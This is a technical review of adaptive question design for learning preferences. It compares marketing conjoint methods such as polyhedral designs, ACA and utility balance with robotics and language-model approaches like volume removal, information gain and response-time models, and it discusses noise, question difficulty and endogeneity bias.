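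In the 2004 simulations, the method did well when respondents answered accurately and badly when they didn't. It did worst with noisy respondents who had similar tastes. With hierarchical Bayes estimates, the typical error in a partworth for these respondents was 1.03 times the average partworth, compared with 0.96 for a conventional fixed design. For accurate respondents with varied tastes, it was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for the fixed design.

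Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, changed the method to allow for wrong answers. They assume that a person picks the best of J options with probability a, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. This is equivalent to assuming that each answer is genuine with probability

r = (Ja − 1) / (J − 1)

and is otherwise a random pick among all the options. With two laptops and a = 0.8, r is 0.6. After the buyer picks the light laptop, the program spreads 60% of its belief evenly over the right half of the rectangle and 40% over the whole rectangle. The left half keeps 20% of the belief, so the true value of $300 is still a candidate.

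The program now has to track many overlapping sets, one for each combination of answers that might be genuine, and after 16 questions there are 65,536 of them. It averages their centres, giving more weight to more likely combinations, and finds the direction that best matches their longest axes. To keep respondents from waiting, it starts with the most likely combinations and stops after one second. The researchers take the value of a from a pilot study.

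The 2007 version can also start from a prior, such as a rough idea of how much most buyers care about each attribute. In simulations with eight questions and hierarchical Bayes estimates, allowing for errors in respondents' answers reduced the average estimation error, which started between 0.44 and 0.63, by 0.003 to 0.018. Adding the prior reduced it by a further 0.002 to 0.046, with the largest gains for accurate respondents. The prior often helped more than the error model did, but it was a rough copy of the distribution used to generate the simulated respondents, and a real survey would rarely have one as good. A field experiment with over 2,200 wine consumers followed.

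### Volume removal

In their driving study, Sadigh and colleagues also tried to shrink the set of possible weights with each question. The possible weights have a probability distribution instead of a hard boundary. Bıyık and Sadigh write the rule like this:

choose the pair (A, B) that maximises min( E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] )

Here E is the average over the current distribution of the weights w. When the person picks A, the program multiplies the belief in each candidate w by P(A | w), the probability of that answer if w were true. This reduces the belief in w by a share 1 − P(A | w), and the average of this share is the volume removed. The word "removal" is slightly misleading, because the program does not eliminate any candidate, as *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* points out. Taking the minimum scores each question by the answer that would remove less, in case the person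 gives that answer.

Several further details make the rule work:

- The cap of 1 on the length of w sets the scale of the weights.
- P(A | w) is the logit formula. To speed up sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace it with min(1, exp(w · z)), where z is the feature difference between A and B. An answer that agrees with w then gets a probability of 1, and one that disagrees by a gap of g gets exp(−g).
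- The distribution soon has a complicated shape, so the program represents it with 1,000 weight vectors. It draws them with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that spends more time where the belief is high.
- An optimiser then searches for the best pair of trajectories. It varies the starting state, the movements of other cars and the two sequences of controls, so every trajectory obeys the simulated car's physics.

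With the exact logit formula, the expected volume removed over the two possible answers is 1 − P(A)² − P(B)², so maximising it means minimising P(A)² + P(B)². In the polyhedral method, Toubia and colleagues minimise π₁² + π₂². The two rules are the same if nobody makes mistakes and all points in the set are equally likely.

Removing volume also has diminishing returns, because a question removes no more volume if asked later than if asked earlier. Mathematicians call this submodularity, and Bıyık's thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), credits Sadigh and colleagues with using it to get a guarantee. A program that always picks the best next question will remove 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy if it can ask about three times as many questions. The guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy of the weights.

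### Both rules on the same rectangle

The table shows the two rules applied to the laptop buyer, starting from the full rectangle with every point equally likely. Fixing the value of money replaces the limit on the length of w.

| Question | Effect on the polyhedral set | Volume removed, exact logit | Volume removed, approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light laptop, or heavy and $400 cheaper | Halves it across the long axis | 0.50 | 0.28 |
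| Longer battery, or shorter and $200 cheaper | Halves it along the long axis | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Light laptop, or heavy and $200 cheaper | Cuts off a quarter or three quarters | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Light laptop, or heavy with a longer battery and $200 cheaper | Halves it diagonally | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Two identical laptops | No cut | 0.50 | 0 |

The polyhedral method picks the first question. Under the exact logit formula, volume removal gives the same top score to every question whose two answers are equally likely, including a choice between two identical laptops. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) notes that a robot learns nothing from such a choice.

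The approximation works better. It gives identical laptops a score of zero, and it scores the first question above the second because candidates differ more in what they would pay for a lighter machine than for a battery. This partly achieves what the longest-axis step does. The diagonal cut scores slightly higher than both because it produces larger utility gaps on average.

The methods also differ in how they use the answer. Suppose the buyer picks the light laptop in the first question. The 2004 method drops the left half of the rectangle, the 2007 version leaves it with 20% of the belief if a is 0.8, and volume removal with the approximation leaves it with 30%. In the 2007 version, every point in the left half loses the same share of its belief, while in volume removal the share depends on how much the buyer would pay for lightness. Points where the buyer would pay $300 keep 61% of their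 original weight before rescaling, and points where the buyer would pay nothing keep 14%. Volume removal seems more realistic here, since people make more mistakes when the options are close.

But the robotics version has a weakness in how it sets the amount of noise. Marketing researchers estimate the noise parameter a from a pilot study. In volume removal, the limit on the length of w also limits the size of the utility gaps, and therefore how consistent the person's answers can be in the model. Measuring speed in different units changes that limit on consistency, even though the person answering is the same.

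### Asking several questions at once

Picking each robot question separately took between 79 and 189 seconds of computing time per question in the five simulated tasks that Bıyık and Sadigh tested. Few people would wait that long 50 times, so the researchers chose ten questions at a time, which reduced the computing time to between four and six seconds per question.

The simplest way to build a batch, scoring every candidate question and taking the top ten, works badly because those ten tend to be nearly identical. Bıyık and Sadigh tried three alternatives, all starting from the 200 highest-scoring questions. One groups them into ten clusters by feature difference and takes the most central question in each. Another does the same but uses only questions on the outer boundary of the 200. The third, successive elimination, finds the two most similar questions, drops the one with the more predictable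 answer, and repeats until ten are left.

In a simple test with noisy simulated answers, successive elimination did best of the batch methods on average, and all three alternatives beat the top-ten method. Picking one question at a time needed the fewest questions in this test, but it did worse than batches in two of the other tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing a ball. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that the optimiser used to pick single questions got stuck on poor ones. The batch methods picked from 500,000 pairs generated in advance, so their time savings do not come from batching alone.

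They proved a guarantee for batches by assuming that nine of the ten questions in each batch remove nothing. The bound is therefore ten times looser than for single questions. It guarantees that the method will remove at least 95% as much volume as the best strategy if it asks about 30 times as many questions. Ten people answered 150 questions each, and in practice about 70 answers were enough for the simulated car to drive sensibly. A follow-up, *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019), drew batches from a probability distribution that favours varied sets of questions.

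Several people can answer the questions in a batch at the same time, but this only makes sense if the designer wants one set of weights for everybody.

### How the two fields dealt with noise

In both fields, researchers began with a rule for shrinking the set of possible weights and revised it within three years to handle noisy answers better. The 2004 marketing method did not account for mistakes when it updated the set, and the 2007 version corrected this. In robotics, the update allowed for noisy answers from the beginning, and researchers instead changed the score for choosing questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) replaced volume removal with information gain, which also takes into account whether the person can answer confidently.

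Judging by their citations, the robotics researchers reinvented the idea. Bıyık and Sadigh list 42 references, including work on recommender systems, dialogue and text classification, but none on conjoint analysis. The two rules share their central calculation, but the robotics researchers had to solve a harder design problem. A marketing researcher picks from a few levels of each attribute, while a robot's trajectories vary continuously and must be physically possible.

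### Work that draws on both fields

Some researchers knew the marketing work. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, cite both polyhedral papers and ask which sequence of questions is best. They measure uncertainty about the weights by entropy, in bits. Halving a set of equally likely weights reduces the entropy by one bit.

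In their model, the person has a true favourite among the options, and noise then sometimes changes the answer. The noise depends only on which option is the favourite, not on how close the options are. This covers the error model of the 2007 polyhedral method. Pallone and colleagues prove that

information about the weights = information about the true favourite

The best question is therefore the one whose answer reveals most about the true favourite. With two options and equal error rates for both, that is a question where both answers are equally likely. Its answer gives one bit of information if people never make mistakes, 0.53 bits if they are right 90% of the time, and 0.28 bits if they are right 80% of the time. At 80%, the designer needs about 3.6 times as many questions as with perfect answers.

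They also show that if the designer can build any options, picking the best next question each time is optimal over a whole interview, up to a constant. Planning ahead gains little because there is always another question that splits what remains as well as possible. Toubia and colleagues had avoided planning ahead because the problem was too hard to solve in many dimensions, and this result suggests that they did not lose much.

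Entropy does not favor the longest-axis step, however. A long strip and a square with the same area have the same entropy, so the $400 question about weight and the $200 question about the battery are equally good under this noise model. A designer who wants precise estimates needs another measure, such as squared error, to justify preferring the square. Pallone and colleagues also looked at how often the estimated weights predict the wrong choice. In their simulations, reducing entropy worked about as well as reducing these wrong predictions directly, and took much less computing.

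Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, keep the polyhedral set but change the goal to recommending a policy, after about ten comparisons between policies, to an agency that houses homeless people in Los Angeles. Some policies do more to prevent people from becoming homeless again, and others distribute housing more equally. The designer does not need to know the agency's weights precisely if every plausible set of weights leads to the same recommendation.

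They choose questions to improve the worst case for the recommended policy. One version maximises the policy's lowest utility across the weights still in the set. The other minimises its largest possible regret, which is how much better another policy could have been. In the laptop example, suppose the maker only needs to decide whether to offer this buyer a light laptop for $100 extra. The useful question is whether the buyer would pay $100, even though a yes would cut off only an eighth of the rectangle.

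Vayanos and colleagues also handle mistakes differently from the 2007 method. They allow each answer to be somewhat inconsistent with the weights, but limit these errors as a group. This keeps the possible weights in a single set, so the program avoids the 65,536 combinations above. However, the optimisation problem is hard because the program has to consider many possible answers before choosing a question. Their approach can also choose all the questions in advance, which suits an agency without a computer at the interview.

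Robotics researchers have made the same criticism of their own rules. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) argues that volume removal and information gain both reduce uncertainty about the weights, even though the robot's behavior is what matters. Han and colleagues' method for language models addresses a similar concern.

### From a handful of weights to thousands

*APReL* (2021), a software library for robot preference learning, still included volume removal as one of several options. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), the library's developers instead chose questions by information gain, citing volume removal's failures and the consistently better results of information gain. This is still the same kind of method, since the program samples possible weights and works out what each answer would reveal about them.

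Language-model researchers mostly represent uncertainty without a polyhedron or a large sample of possible weights. The D-optimal methods and Zhao and Jun's criterion use an information matrix instead. Bıyık and Sadigh's robot tasks had at most six features, which they covered with 1,000 samples. Covering the 4,000 features in a reward model's last layer this way would be impractical, and the weights in the network's other layers are uncertain too.

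An ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately, is a substitute that needs less computation. Christiano and colleagues used one in 2017, so it is not a recent replacement for volume removal. They chose the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions varied most. Each model serves as one sampled weight vector, so a designer could also use the ensemble to calculate information gain. But a few models cover far fewer possibilities than 1,000 samples do, and if they are all trained on the same wrong labels, they may make the same wrong prediction.

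## How close the two options should be

Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Under volume removal, the robot would ask the owner to choose between a movement at 4.9 metres per second and one at 5.1, because the answer would halve the range of possible speeds. But the owner probably can't see the difference. *Asking Easy Questions* uses this example to show what can go wrong when a program picks questions whose answers it can't predict, since the near-equal options that make an answer unpredictable also make the question hard.

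The logit model accounts for part of this problem, and a designer who trusts it will still keep the options fairly close, with choice probabilities of 74% and 26% when there are four weights to estimate. However, the model assumes that response error is the same size in every question. If people also get more careless or confused when the options are close, the designer should move them further apart.

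### The case for hard questions

Johnson's ACA program used utility balance, pairing products whose estimated utilities were as nearly equal as possible. Hauser and Toubia review the reasons researchers had given for such questions in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (2005). Huber and Hansen reported in 1986 that respondents took more interest in pairs that were hard to judge. Orme suggested in 1999 that a difficult choice provides better information. Haaijer, Kamakura and Wedel suggested in 2000 that people spend longer on balanced choices and therefore make fewer mistakes.

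These ideas fit a theory that Steven Shugan published in 1980, in which the effort of making a choice is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in utility between the options. Halving the difference makes the choice take four times the effort. But the theory could also count against hard questions, since respondents who are unwilling to make that effort may guess.

ACA asks metric questions, in which people say by how much they prefer one option. Hauser and Toubia used data from a survey about laptop bags to check how balance affects the answers. The bags had nine optional features and cost either $70 or $100. The survey randomly assigned 88 people to a fixed orthogonal design, in which the features vary independently, and 80 people to questions chosen by ACA. Response error was 16% larger in the ACA group, a statistically significant difference. If that figure refers to the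 standard deviation of the error, ACA would need about 35% more answers to reach the same precision, even if its questions were otherwise as good.

This is only one survey. ACA's questions differed from the fixed ones in more than closeness, so closeness may not explain the whole 16%. The estimation method may also have understated the error in the ACA group. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that hard questions make people more accurate.

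### Balance in metric and choice questions

A metric survey made up of perfectly balanced questions can't measure how strongly a buyer cares about each feature, even if response error stays the same. Suppose a buyer's partworths for a low price and a low weight are 2 and 1, and every question offers two laptops of equal utility to this buyer. Apart from random error, this buyer will answer zero every time, as will a buyer whose partworths are 4 and 2 and one who doesn't care about price or weight. The survey can't distinguish these three buyers, however many such questions it includes.

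In matrix terms, perfect balance means that w · z = 0 for every question, so the matrix Σ zzᵀ is singular. Its determinant is then zero, and the confidence region is unbounded in at least one direction. Approximate balance causes a milder form of this problem. In the earlier worked example, where one attribute sets the utility gap u in every question, the determinant for metric questions is proportional to u². Halving every gap therefore divides the determinant by four, and with ten weights the researcher needs about 15% more answers to compensate.

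Hauser and Toubia simulated a survey with ten features and found that ACA's questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed orthogonal design. If efficiency is proportional to the number of answers, as it is usually defined, ACA would need about 36% more answers to match the fixed design. Balance also biases the estimates when a program chooses questions based on a person's earlier answers (see the next section).

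Moving the options in a choice question closer together can help up to a point. In one of Huber and Zwerina's examples, swapping and relabelling improved efficiency by 33%. In the improved design, 11 of the 15 pairs were balanced, while none were in the orthogonal design. Hauser and Toubia think it was right to leave the other four unbalanced.

They also prove (Proposition 2) that, for choices between two options, more accurate respondents justify more balance if the designer wants to minimise the sum of the variances of the weights. The D-optimal gap from the earlier example also shrinks in dollar terms as respondents become more accurate. With two weights, the best gap is 1.54 units of utility, which is $308 for a buyer to whom one unit is worth $200. For a buyer who answers twice as consistently, one unit is worth $100, so the best gap is $154. The predicted split is 82/18 for both buyers.

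A designer could use this result to give close pairs to experts and clearer pairs to careless labelers. But it assumes each person's accuracy is fixed, so it does not cover the case where the same person becomes less accurate as the options get closer.

### Simulated respondents and real ones

By 2012, Huber had become less enthusiastic about balance. In a conference paper (Sawtooth Software, 2012), he describes an experiment he had run several years earlier with Sawtooth's founder and others. They added balance to the company's program for designing choice surveys by swapping up to three attribute levels in each question. In simulations, the balanced surveys needed 20% fewer respondents to reach the same precision. With real respondents, they saw no appreciable improvement in predicting individual choices or market shares for products outside the estimation data.

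Huber's explanation is that simulated respondents follow the logit model, whereas real people made larger errors on the balanced questions. Errors about 12% larger would be enough to cancel the gain, because needing 20% fewer people means that each answer carries 25% more information, and the information in an answer falls with the square of the size of the error. Hauser and Toubia's 16% is in the same range, although it comes from metric questions.

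Huber still recommends designing with moderate guesses about the weights, mainly to avoid questions in which one option is better on every attribute. He also cites a laptop survey by Keith Chrzan which suggests that closeness is only one source of difficulty. The laptops in each question differed on all seven attributes in one version and on only three in the other, which halved the statistical efficiency. Yet the three-attribute version, which was easier, better predicted choices between full seven-attribute laptops, with an average error of 4% compared with 6%.

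Reed Johnson, Jui-Chen Yang and Ateesha Mohamed of the Research Triangle Institute make a broader defence of statistically imperfect designs in the same Sawtooth Software volume. (This Johnson is not Sawtooth's founder.) They drew random samples of respondents from 29 health surveys, with 10,000 draws at each of 15 sample sizes from 25 to 1,000. For each sample, they fitted a logit model and calculated the utility gap between the best and worst possible treatments. The less this gap varied between samples, the more precise the survey.

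They then used a regression to see which survey features went with greater precision. Adding 100 people to a sample of 250 improved precision by about 20%. A 25% better score for design efficiency improved it by only 2.3%, although it should have the same effect as 25% more respondents, which is about 12%. Each additional attribute reduced precision by 5.6%, and asking more than nine or ten questions also reduced it.

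Johnson, Yang and Mohamed suggest that efficient designs can lose some of their advantage by asking questions that people struggle with. For example, a design that varies pain and restrictions on daily life independently will include one patient with mild pain and severe restrictions, and another with severe pain and mild restrictions. Respondents may find these patients implausible and ignore one of the attributes. Leaving out both combinations creates a correlation of 0.5 between the attributes, but the authors think this can be worthwhile. They recommend simpler questions and somewhat larger samples.

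The study's regression did not measure how close the options were, so it cannot show what the best gap between them is. All 29 surveys also used efficient designs, so it is hard to tell how much worse a really poor design would do. The study is better evidence against pursuing the last few percent of efficiency than against efficient design in general.

### Why identical options can win

With the exact logit formula, volume removal gave its top score to a choice between two identical laptops, among others. The robotics researchers behind *Asking Easy Questions*, led by Bıyık, proved that the same happens with any number of options. Let P̄(q) be the probability that the person picks option q, averaged over all the weights that are still plausible. The expected volume removed is

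1 − Σ P̄(q)²

The average probabilities of the K options add up to 1, so their squares add up to at least 1/K, and no question can score more than 1 − 1/K. A question with K identical options reaches this maximum, because the person picks each option with probability 1/K whatever the weights are.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier experiments. The researchers say this is because the search for the best question tends to stop at a local optimum, where the options differ and the answer is informative. A better optimiser could therefore make the robot learn more slowly.

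### Subtracting the person's uncertainty

They replaced volume removal with information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of the weights. It is equal to

H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty about the answer, averaged over the plausible weights. A good question is one the person can answer confidently even though the robot cannot predict the answer.

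To calculate the gain, the program draws M plausible weight vectors and adds up

(1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | w) log₂[P(q | w) / P̄(q)]

If half of the sampled weight vectors predict a 90% chance of choosing A and the other half predict a 90% chance of choosing B, the average probability of each answer is 0.5. Every sample contributes 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits, so the information gain is also 0.53 bits. For two identical options, every probability is 0.5, every logarithm is zero, and the gain is zero. Volume removal gives both questions a score of 0.5.

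| Predicted chances of choosing A and B | Volume removed | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 for all samples | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 60/40 for half, 40/60 for half | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 90/10 for half, 10/90 for half | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 90/10 for all samples | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The third question gives about 18 times as much information as the second. The last question is just as easy as the third, but the robot learns nothing from it because all the plausible weights predict the same answer.

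Information gain also has a simple link to the Fisher information matrix. When the plausible weights differ only a little, the gain is approximately

p(1 − p) × (variance of the utility gap) / (2 ln 2)

The variance here is across the plausible weights. For the 60/40 question, the formula gives 0.030 bits; the exact value is 0.029. The formula favors questions where the gap is near zero on average, which makes p(1 − p) large, but varies widely across the plausible weights.

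At the start of an interview, the plausible weights are far apart, so the program can find questions whose answers it cannot predict but that the person finds easy. Later, the plausible weights are closer together, and a question whose answer the program cannot predict is usually a close call for the person too. This fits the simulation results, in which information gain reduced wrong answers most in the early questions.

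The simulations covered four tasks: a simple dynamical system, driving, tossing an object into baskets, and moving a robot arm among obstacles. For each task, the researchers generated 100 sets of true weights and simulated a person's answers with the logit model. Information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal in all four tasks. Its questions also led to slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did.

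A user study then tested the methods with 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, they were also significantly less likely to say they could not tell the options in those questions apart.

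At the end of those simulations, participants compared two final behaviours, one based on the weights from each method, and preferred the one learned with information gain (p < 0.05). This is good evidence that information gain is better than volume removal, but volume removal is a weak baseline because it can give its best score to two identical options. The user study did not include random questions or a fixed design.

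### Letting people say that the options are about equal

A person who sees no difference between two options could say so instead of guessing. Bıyık's team added an "About Equal" answer to the logit model, building on a 1977 paper by K. Krishnan in *Management Science*. The model has a parameter δ for the smallest difference that a person can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − [U(A) − U(B)]))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) P(A) P(B)

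With δ = 1, the value used in the simulations, the person answers "About Equal" 46% of the time when the two options are exactly tied, 22% when the gap between them is 2, and 4% when it is 4. With δ = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary logit model.

The additional "About Equal" answer reduced wrong choices and sped up learning, even when the program did not know δ. Part of the benefit came from fewer mistakes, but the answer is also informative because it indicates that the two utilities are similar. When the researchers discarded these answers, the program learned more slowly in three of the four tasks. The user study did not include this option, which real people might use to avoid thinking.

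The researchers also let each question carry a penalty, such as one for the time it takes to answer. The program subtracts the penalty from the information gain and stops when no remaining question is worth asking. One of their penalties is smaller for pairs that differ mostly in a single feature, because people may find them easier to interpret. Chrzan's easier laptop survey limited the number of differences for similar reasons.

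### When the noise model is wrong

Information gain accounts for difficulty only through P(q | w), the assumed model of the person's choices. Under the logit model, two options with a utility gap of 2.2 always produce a 90/10 split, whether they differ in one feature or in seven. If a seven-feature difference confuses people and the real split is 80/20, the gain for the third question in the table falls from 0.53 to 0.28 bits. The program would then overestimate the question's gain by almost a factor of two and give the answer too much weight.

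*Asking Easy Questions* acknowledges that its method works only as well as its model of the person, and suggests learning a noise parameter for each user. This would help with people who are careless in general, but not with Huber's problem, in which the same respondents made larger errors on some questions than on others. To handle that, the designer would have to let the error depend on the question and use real answers to estimate how it varies.

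People may also skip a difficult question. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) multiplies the information gain of each question by the chance that someone will answer it. A question with a gain of 1 bit and a 50% response rate scores 0.5, so the program chooses one with a gain of 0.7 bits and a 90% response rate, which scores 0.63. The program estimates response rates during the survey by counting answered and skipped questions.

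In the simulation, a population chose among seven products, and each question offered a subset of two or more to pick from. Plain information gain can favour questions that few people answer, and after 100 questions its squared error in the estimated shares was 0.0152, worse than the 0.0130 for random questions. Weighting information gain by the response rate reduced the error to 0.0119, or 0.0117 with a faster approximate search.

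The response rate in this method depends only on the number of options, so the program treats a near-tie between two products like any other pair. A designer could make the rate also depend on the estimated gap between the products. But the response rate cannot replace a good model of errors, because an unanswered question only wastes time, while a careless answer also distorts the program's estimates. Fukuda and Inoue tested their method only on simulated respondents, so their results do not show how often real people would skip questions with close options.

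### Close pairs of text

Language-model researchers disagree about whether to choose close pairs. Zhao and Jun start from the intuition that near-ties are informative because they are the most ambiguous pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) applies a similar idea to comparisons that already have labels. It ranks pairs by the gap between the two options' rewards, as implied by a DPO-trained model, and keeps those with a gap below a threshold. The reasoning is that a model has most to learn from pairs whose options it can't easily tell apart.

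*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports the opposite. It compared rules for choosing which two responses to label, and two rules that favour large gaps in quality produced the best data for training reward models. The paper attributes this to such pairs giving a less noisy signal than two responses of similar quality. Dueling bandit methods, which learn by repeatedly comparing promising options, did worse than picking pairs at random.

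The best rule also depended on what the data was used for. DeltaQwen, another method that favours large gaps, produced the best data for DPO but did worse than random selection for reward models. The researchers think DeltaQwen's pairs are too similar to the training data of the language models that wrote them.

Part of the disagreement may arise because a small estimated gap can have two causes. The responses may be about equally good, as in the first question in the earlier table, where the gain is zero. Or the reward model may be uncertain which is better, as in the third question, where the gain is 0.53 bits. A label is worth paying for only when the model is uncertain. A ranking by one model's estimated gap cannot separate these cases, but an ensemble can, since its members will all give equally good responses similar scores, but will rank the responses differently when there is uncertainty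 about which is better.

A reward model can learn little from some pairs of responses with close scores. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) takes pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model scored the responses, and ranks them by the difference between their scores. One of the closest pairs is "Hello!" and "I'm doing well, thank you for asking!" One of the widest is a statement that rhinoceroses are large land mammals and a claim that flying rhinos exist. Choosing only wide pairs also has a drawback, because a reward model may already rank them correctly.

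By the report's standard, robotics researchers *reinvented* the lesson that a question whose answer is hard to predict can be too hard to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* cites several works on choice models but no conjoint studies. Language-model researchers have *partly learned* the lesson. *ActiveUltraFeedback* recognises that close pairs produce noisier labels, but an equivalent of Huber's test would need to measure whether human labelers make more mistakes on those pairs than the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

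### What response times add

In 2000, Haaijer, Kamakura and Wedel published a marketing study that analysed how long people took to answer choice questions. Machine-learning researchers have recently started using the same measurement, drawing on psychology and neuroscience. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that response times take almost no effort to collect. People tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger, so a fast answer suggests a wide gap between the two options.

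*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a limit. The evidence drifts towards the better response at a speed equal to the reward gap u, and the person chooses when it reaches ½ or −½. The chance of choosing the better response then follows the logit formula, and the average response time is

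tanh(u/2) / (2u)

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better response | Average time (in the model's units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.12 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.08 |

As the gap grows from 4 to 6, the choices barely change, but the average response time falls by almost a third. If the designer codes each choice as 1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average response time is exactly 2u. Response times can therefore show how strong a preference is even when almost everybody chooses the same option, so a designer who records them has less need for close questions.

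The model also offers another possible explanation for the marketing evidence that people spend longer on balanced choices. In the model, people are both slowest and least accurate when the options are tied. They take longer because the evidence is weak, not because they are being more careful. Hard questions would improve accuracy only if people also required more evidence before answering, which would mean moving the limits further apart.

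*Preference Learning with Response Time* combines choices and response times in one loss function, designed so that small errors in the model of response times do not bias the reward weights. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times to estimate the strength of preferences, but warns that the relationship is complex. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead uses a language model to judge which of two preferences is stronger. With text, a labeler may take two minutes because the responses are close or because they are long, so the designer would have to adjust for length before using time to measure closeness.

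## Bias when earlier errors shape later questions

When a program uses earlier answers to choose the next question, a mistake in an answer enters the estimates directly and also changes what the program asks next. Economists call this dependence endogeneity. It can bias the estimates in a predictable direction even if people's mistakes average zero. Hauser and Toubia demonstrated this for ACA's utility-balanced metric questions.

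### One error in a two-question interview

Suppose a laptop buyer's partworths are 2 for the low price and 1 for the low weight. The program first asks how much the buyer prefers a cheap, heavy laptop to an expensive, light one. The true answer is 1, but the buyer makes an error of +2 or −2 with equal probability, so the answer given is 3 or −1. The second question is about price alone or weight alone, and the buyer answers it correctly.

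After an answer of 3, price seems to matter more than weight. The pair that differs only in weight then looks better balanced, so the program asks about weight. After an answer of −1, it asks about price. In both cases, it calculates the other partworth from the first answer.

| Error in first answer | First answer | Second question and answer | Estimate for price | Estimate for weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
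| +2 | 3 | Weight: 1 | 4 | 1 |
| −2 | −1 | Price: 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1 | | 3 | 2 |

Both averages are too high by 1, which is 50% of the true value for price and 100% for weight. The ratio between them is also wrong. The two prices differ by $1,000, so this buyer would pay $500 more for the lighter laptop, but the average estimates imply $667.

A fixed survey that always asked about weight second would avoid this problem, because it would estimate the price partworth as 4 after one error and 0 after the other, which averages 2. The adaptive program never produces the 0. When the error is negative, it switches to the price question, and the error then raises the estimate for weight instead of lowering the estimate for price.

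Hauser and Toubia prove the general result for two features. Let g be the true difference between the partworths and e the error in the first answer. The upward bias is the same for both partworths:

bias = P(e > −g) × E[e | e > −g]

Since the bias is the same size for both, it is proportionally larger for the smaller partworth. (The last sentence of the proof in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* has this the wrong way round, but the formulas above it are right.)

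If the errors are normally distributed, the bias falls quickly as people become more accurate. With g = 1, the bias is 0.70 when the standard deviation of the error is 2, 0.24 when it is 1, and 0.03 when it is 0.5.

### The winner's curse

Hauser and Toubia explain the bias in ACA by the winner's curse. In an auction for something that is worth the same to everyone, the winner is likely to be a bidder who has overestimated its value. ACA selects the pair with the smallest predicted gap in utility, and that gap can be small because the options really are close or because the prediction is wrong.

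Suppose two candidate questions each have a true gap of 1, and each prediction is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. The smaller of the two predictions is 0.5 three times out of four, and averages 0.75. With ten such candidates, the smallest prediction is almost always 0.5. ACA chooses from far more candidates. The simulations had 1,470 possible questions, of which Sawtooth recommends asking about 20.

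The buyer's answer therefore tends to show a larger gap than the program predicted. To fit the answer, the program raises the partworths on the preferred side and lowers those on the other side. These changes don't cancel out, and the average partworth drifts upwards. Small partworths are more likely to move with the average, because a balanced question about three features often sets two features with small partworths against one with a large partworth.

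Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 respondents who all had the same ten partworths, from 10 to 100, and answered 20 questions each. ACA's questions led to estimates that were 18% too high for the smallest partworth and about 12% too high for the largest. Price had the second smallest partworth, which was inflated more than most, so the estimates understated what people would pay for the valuable features. The most valuable feature was worth $150 but was estimated at $142, so a manufacturer who could add it for $145 would wrongly leave it out. In the two-laptop example, price has the larger partworth, so the estimates overstate what people would pay.

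Four further simulations tested the explanation:

1. Hauser and Toubia removed utility balance from ACA's rule for picking questions. The average bias fell from 4.21, on partworths that averaged about 50, to 0.11, which was not statistically significant.
2. They restored utility balance but allowed only questions with equal numbers of features on each side, so that the increases and decreases should roughly cancel. The bias was −0.25, again not significant.
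3. They varied the length of the interview. The bias grew over about the first 20 questions, then levelled off and fell slightly up to question 40. Ordinary noise would have averaged out as the interview got longer.
4. They kept the questions that ACA had chosen but replaced the answers with new ones containing fresh errors. The bias disappeared.

The fourth test is the most convincing because it keeps the questions identical and removes only their link with the errors. In the two-laptop example, we would keep the weight question that followed an answer of 3 but ask the first question again. The new first answer would be 3 or −1, and the estimates would average 2 and 1.

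### The laptop-bag survey

The survey of laptop bags gives some evidence from real people. After 16 questions, the average partworths in the ACA group (80 people) were about 40% larger than those in the fixed-design group (88 people). The estimated value of a handle was $28 in the ACA group and $16 in the fixed-design group, so a company that planned to charge $20 for one would have reached opposite decisions depending on which estimate it used.

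These differences are too large and too uneven for the winner's curse to explain alone. Hauser and Toubia's simulations suggest a bias of 12–18%. Some partworths, such as the one for a logo, were lower in the ACA group, and small partworths were not significantly more inflated than large ones. The two groups may have differed by chance. People may also stretch their answers to use the whole rating scale, as Green, Krieger and Agarwal suggested in 1991. This would inflate the estimates further if most questions compare options that people like about equally.

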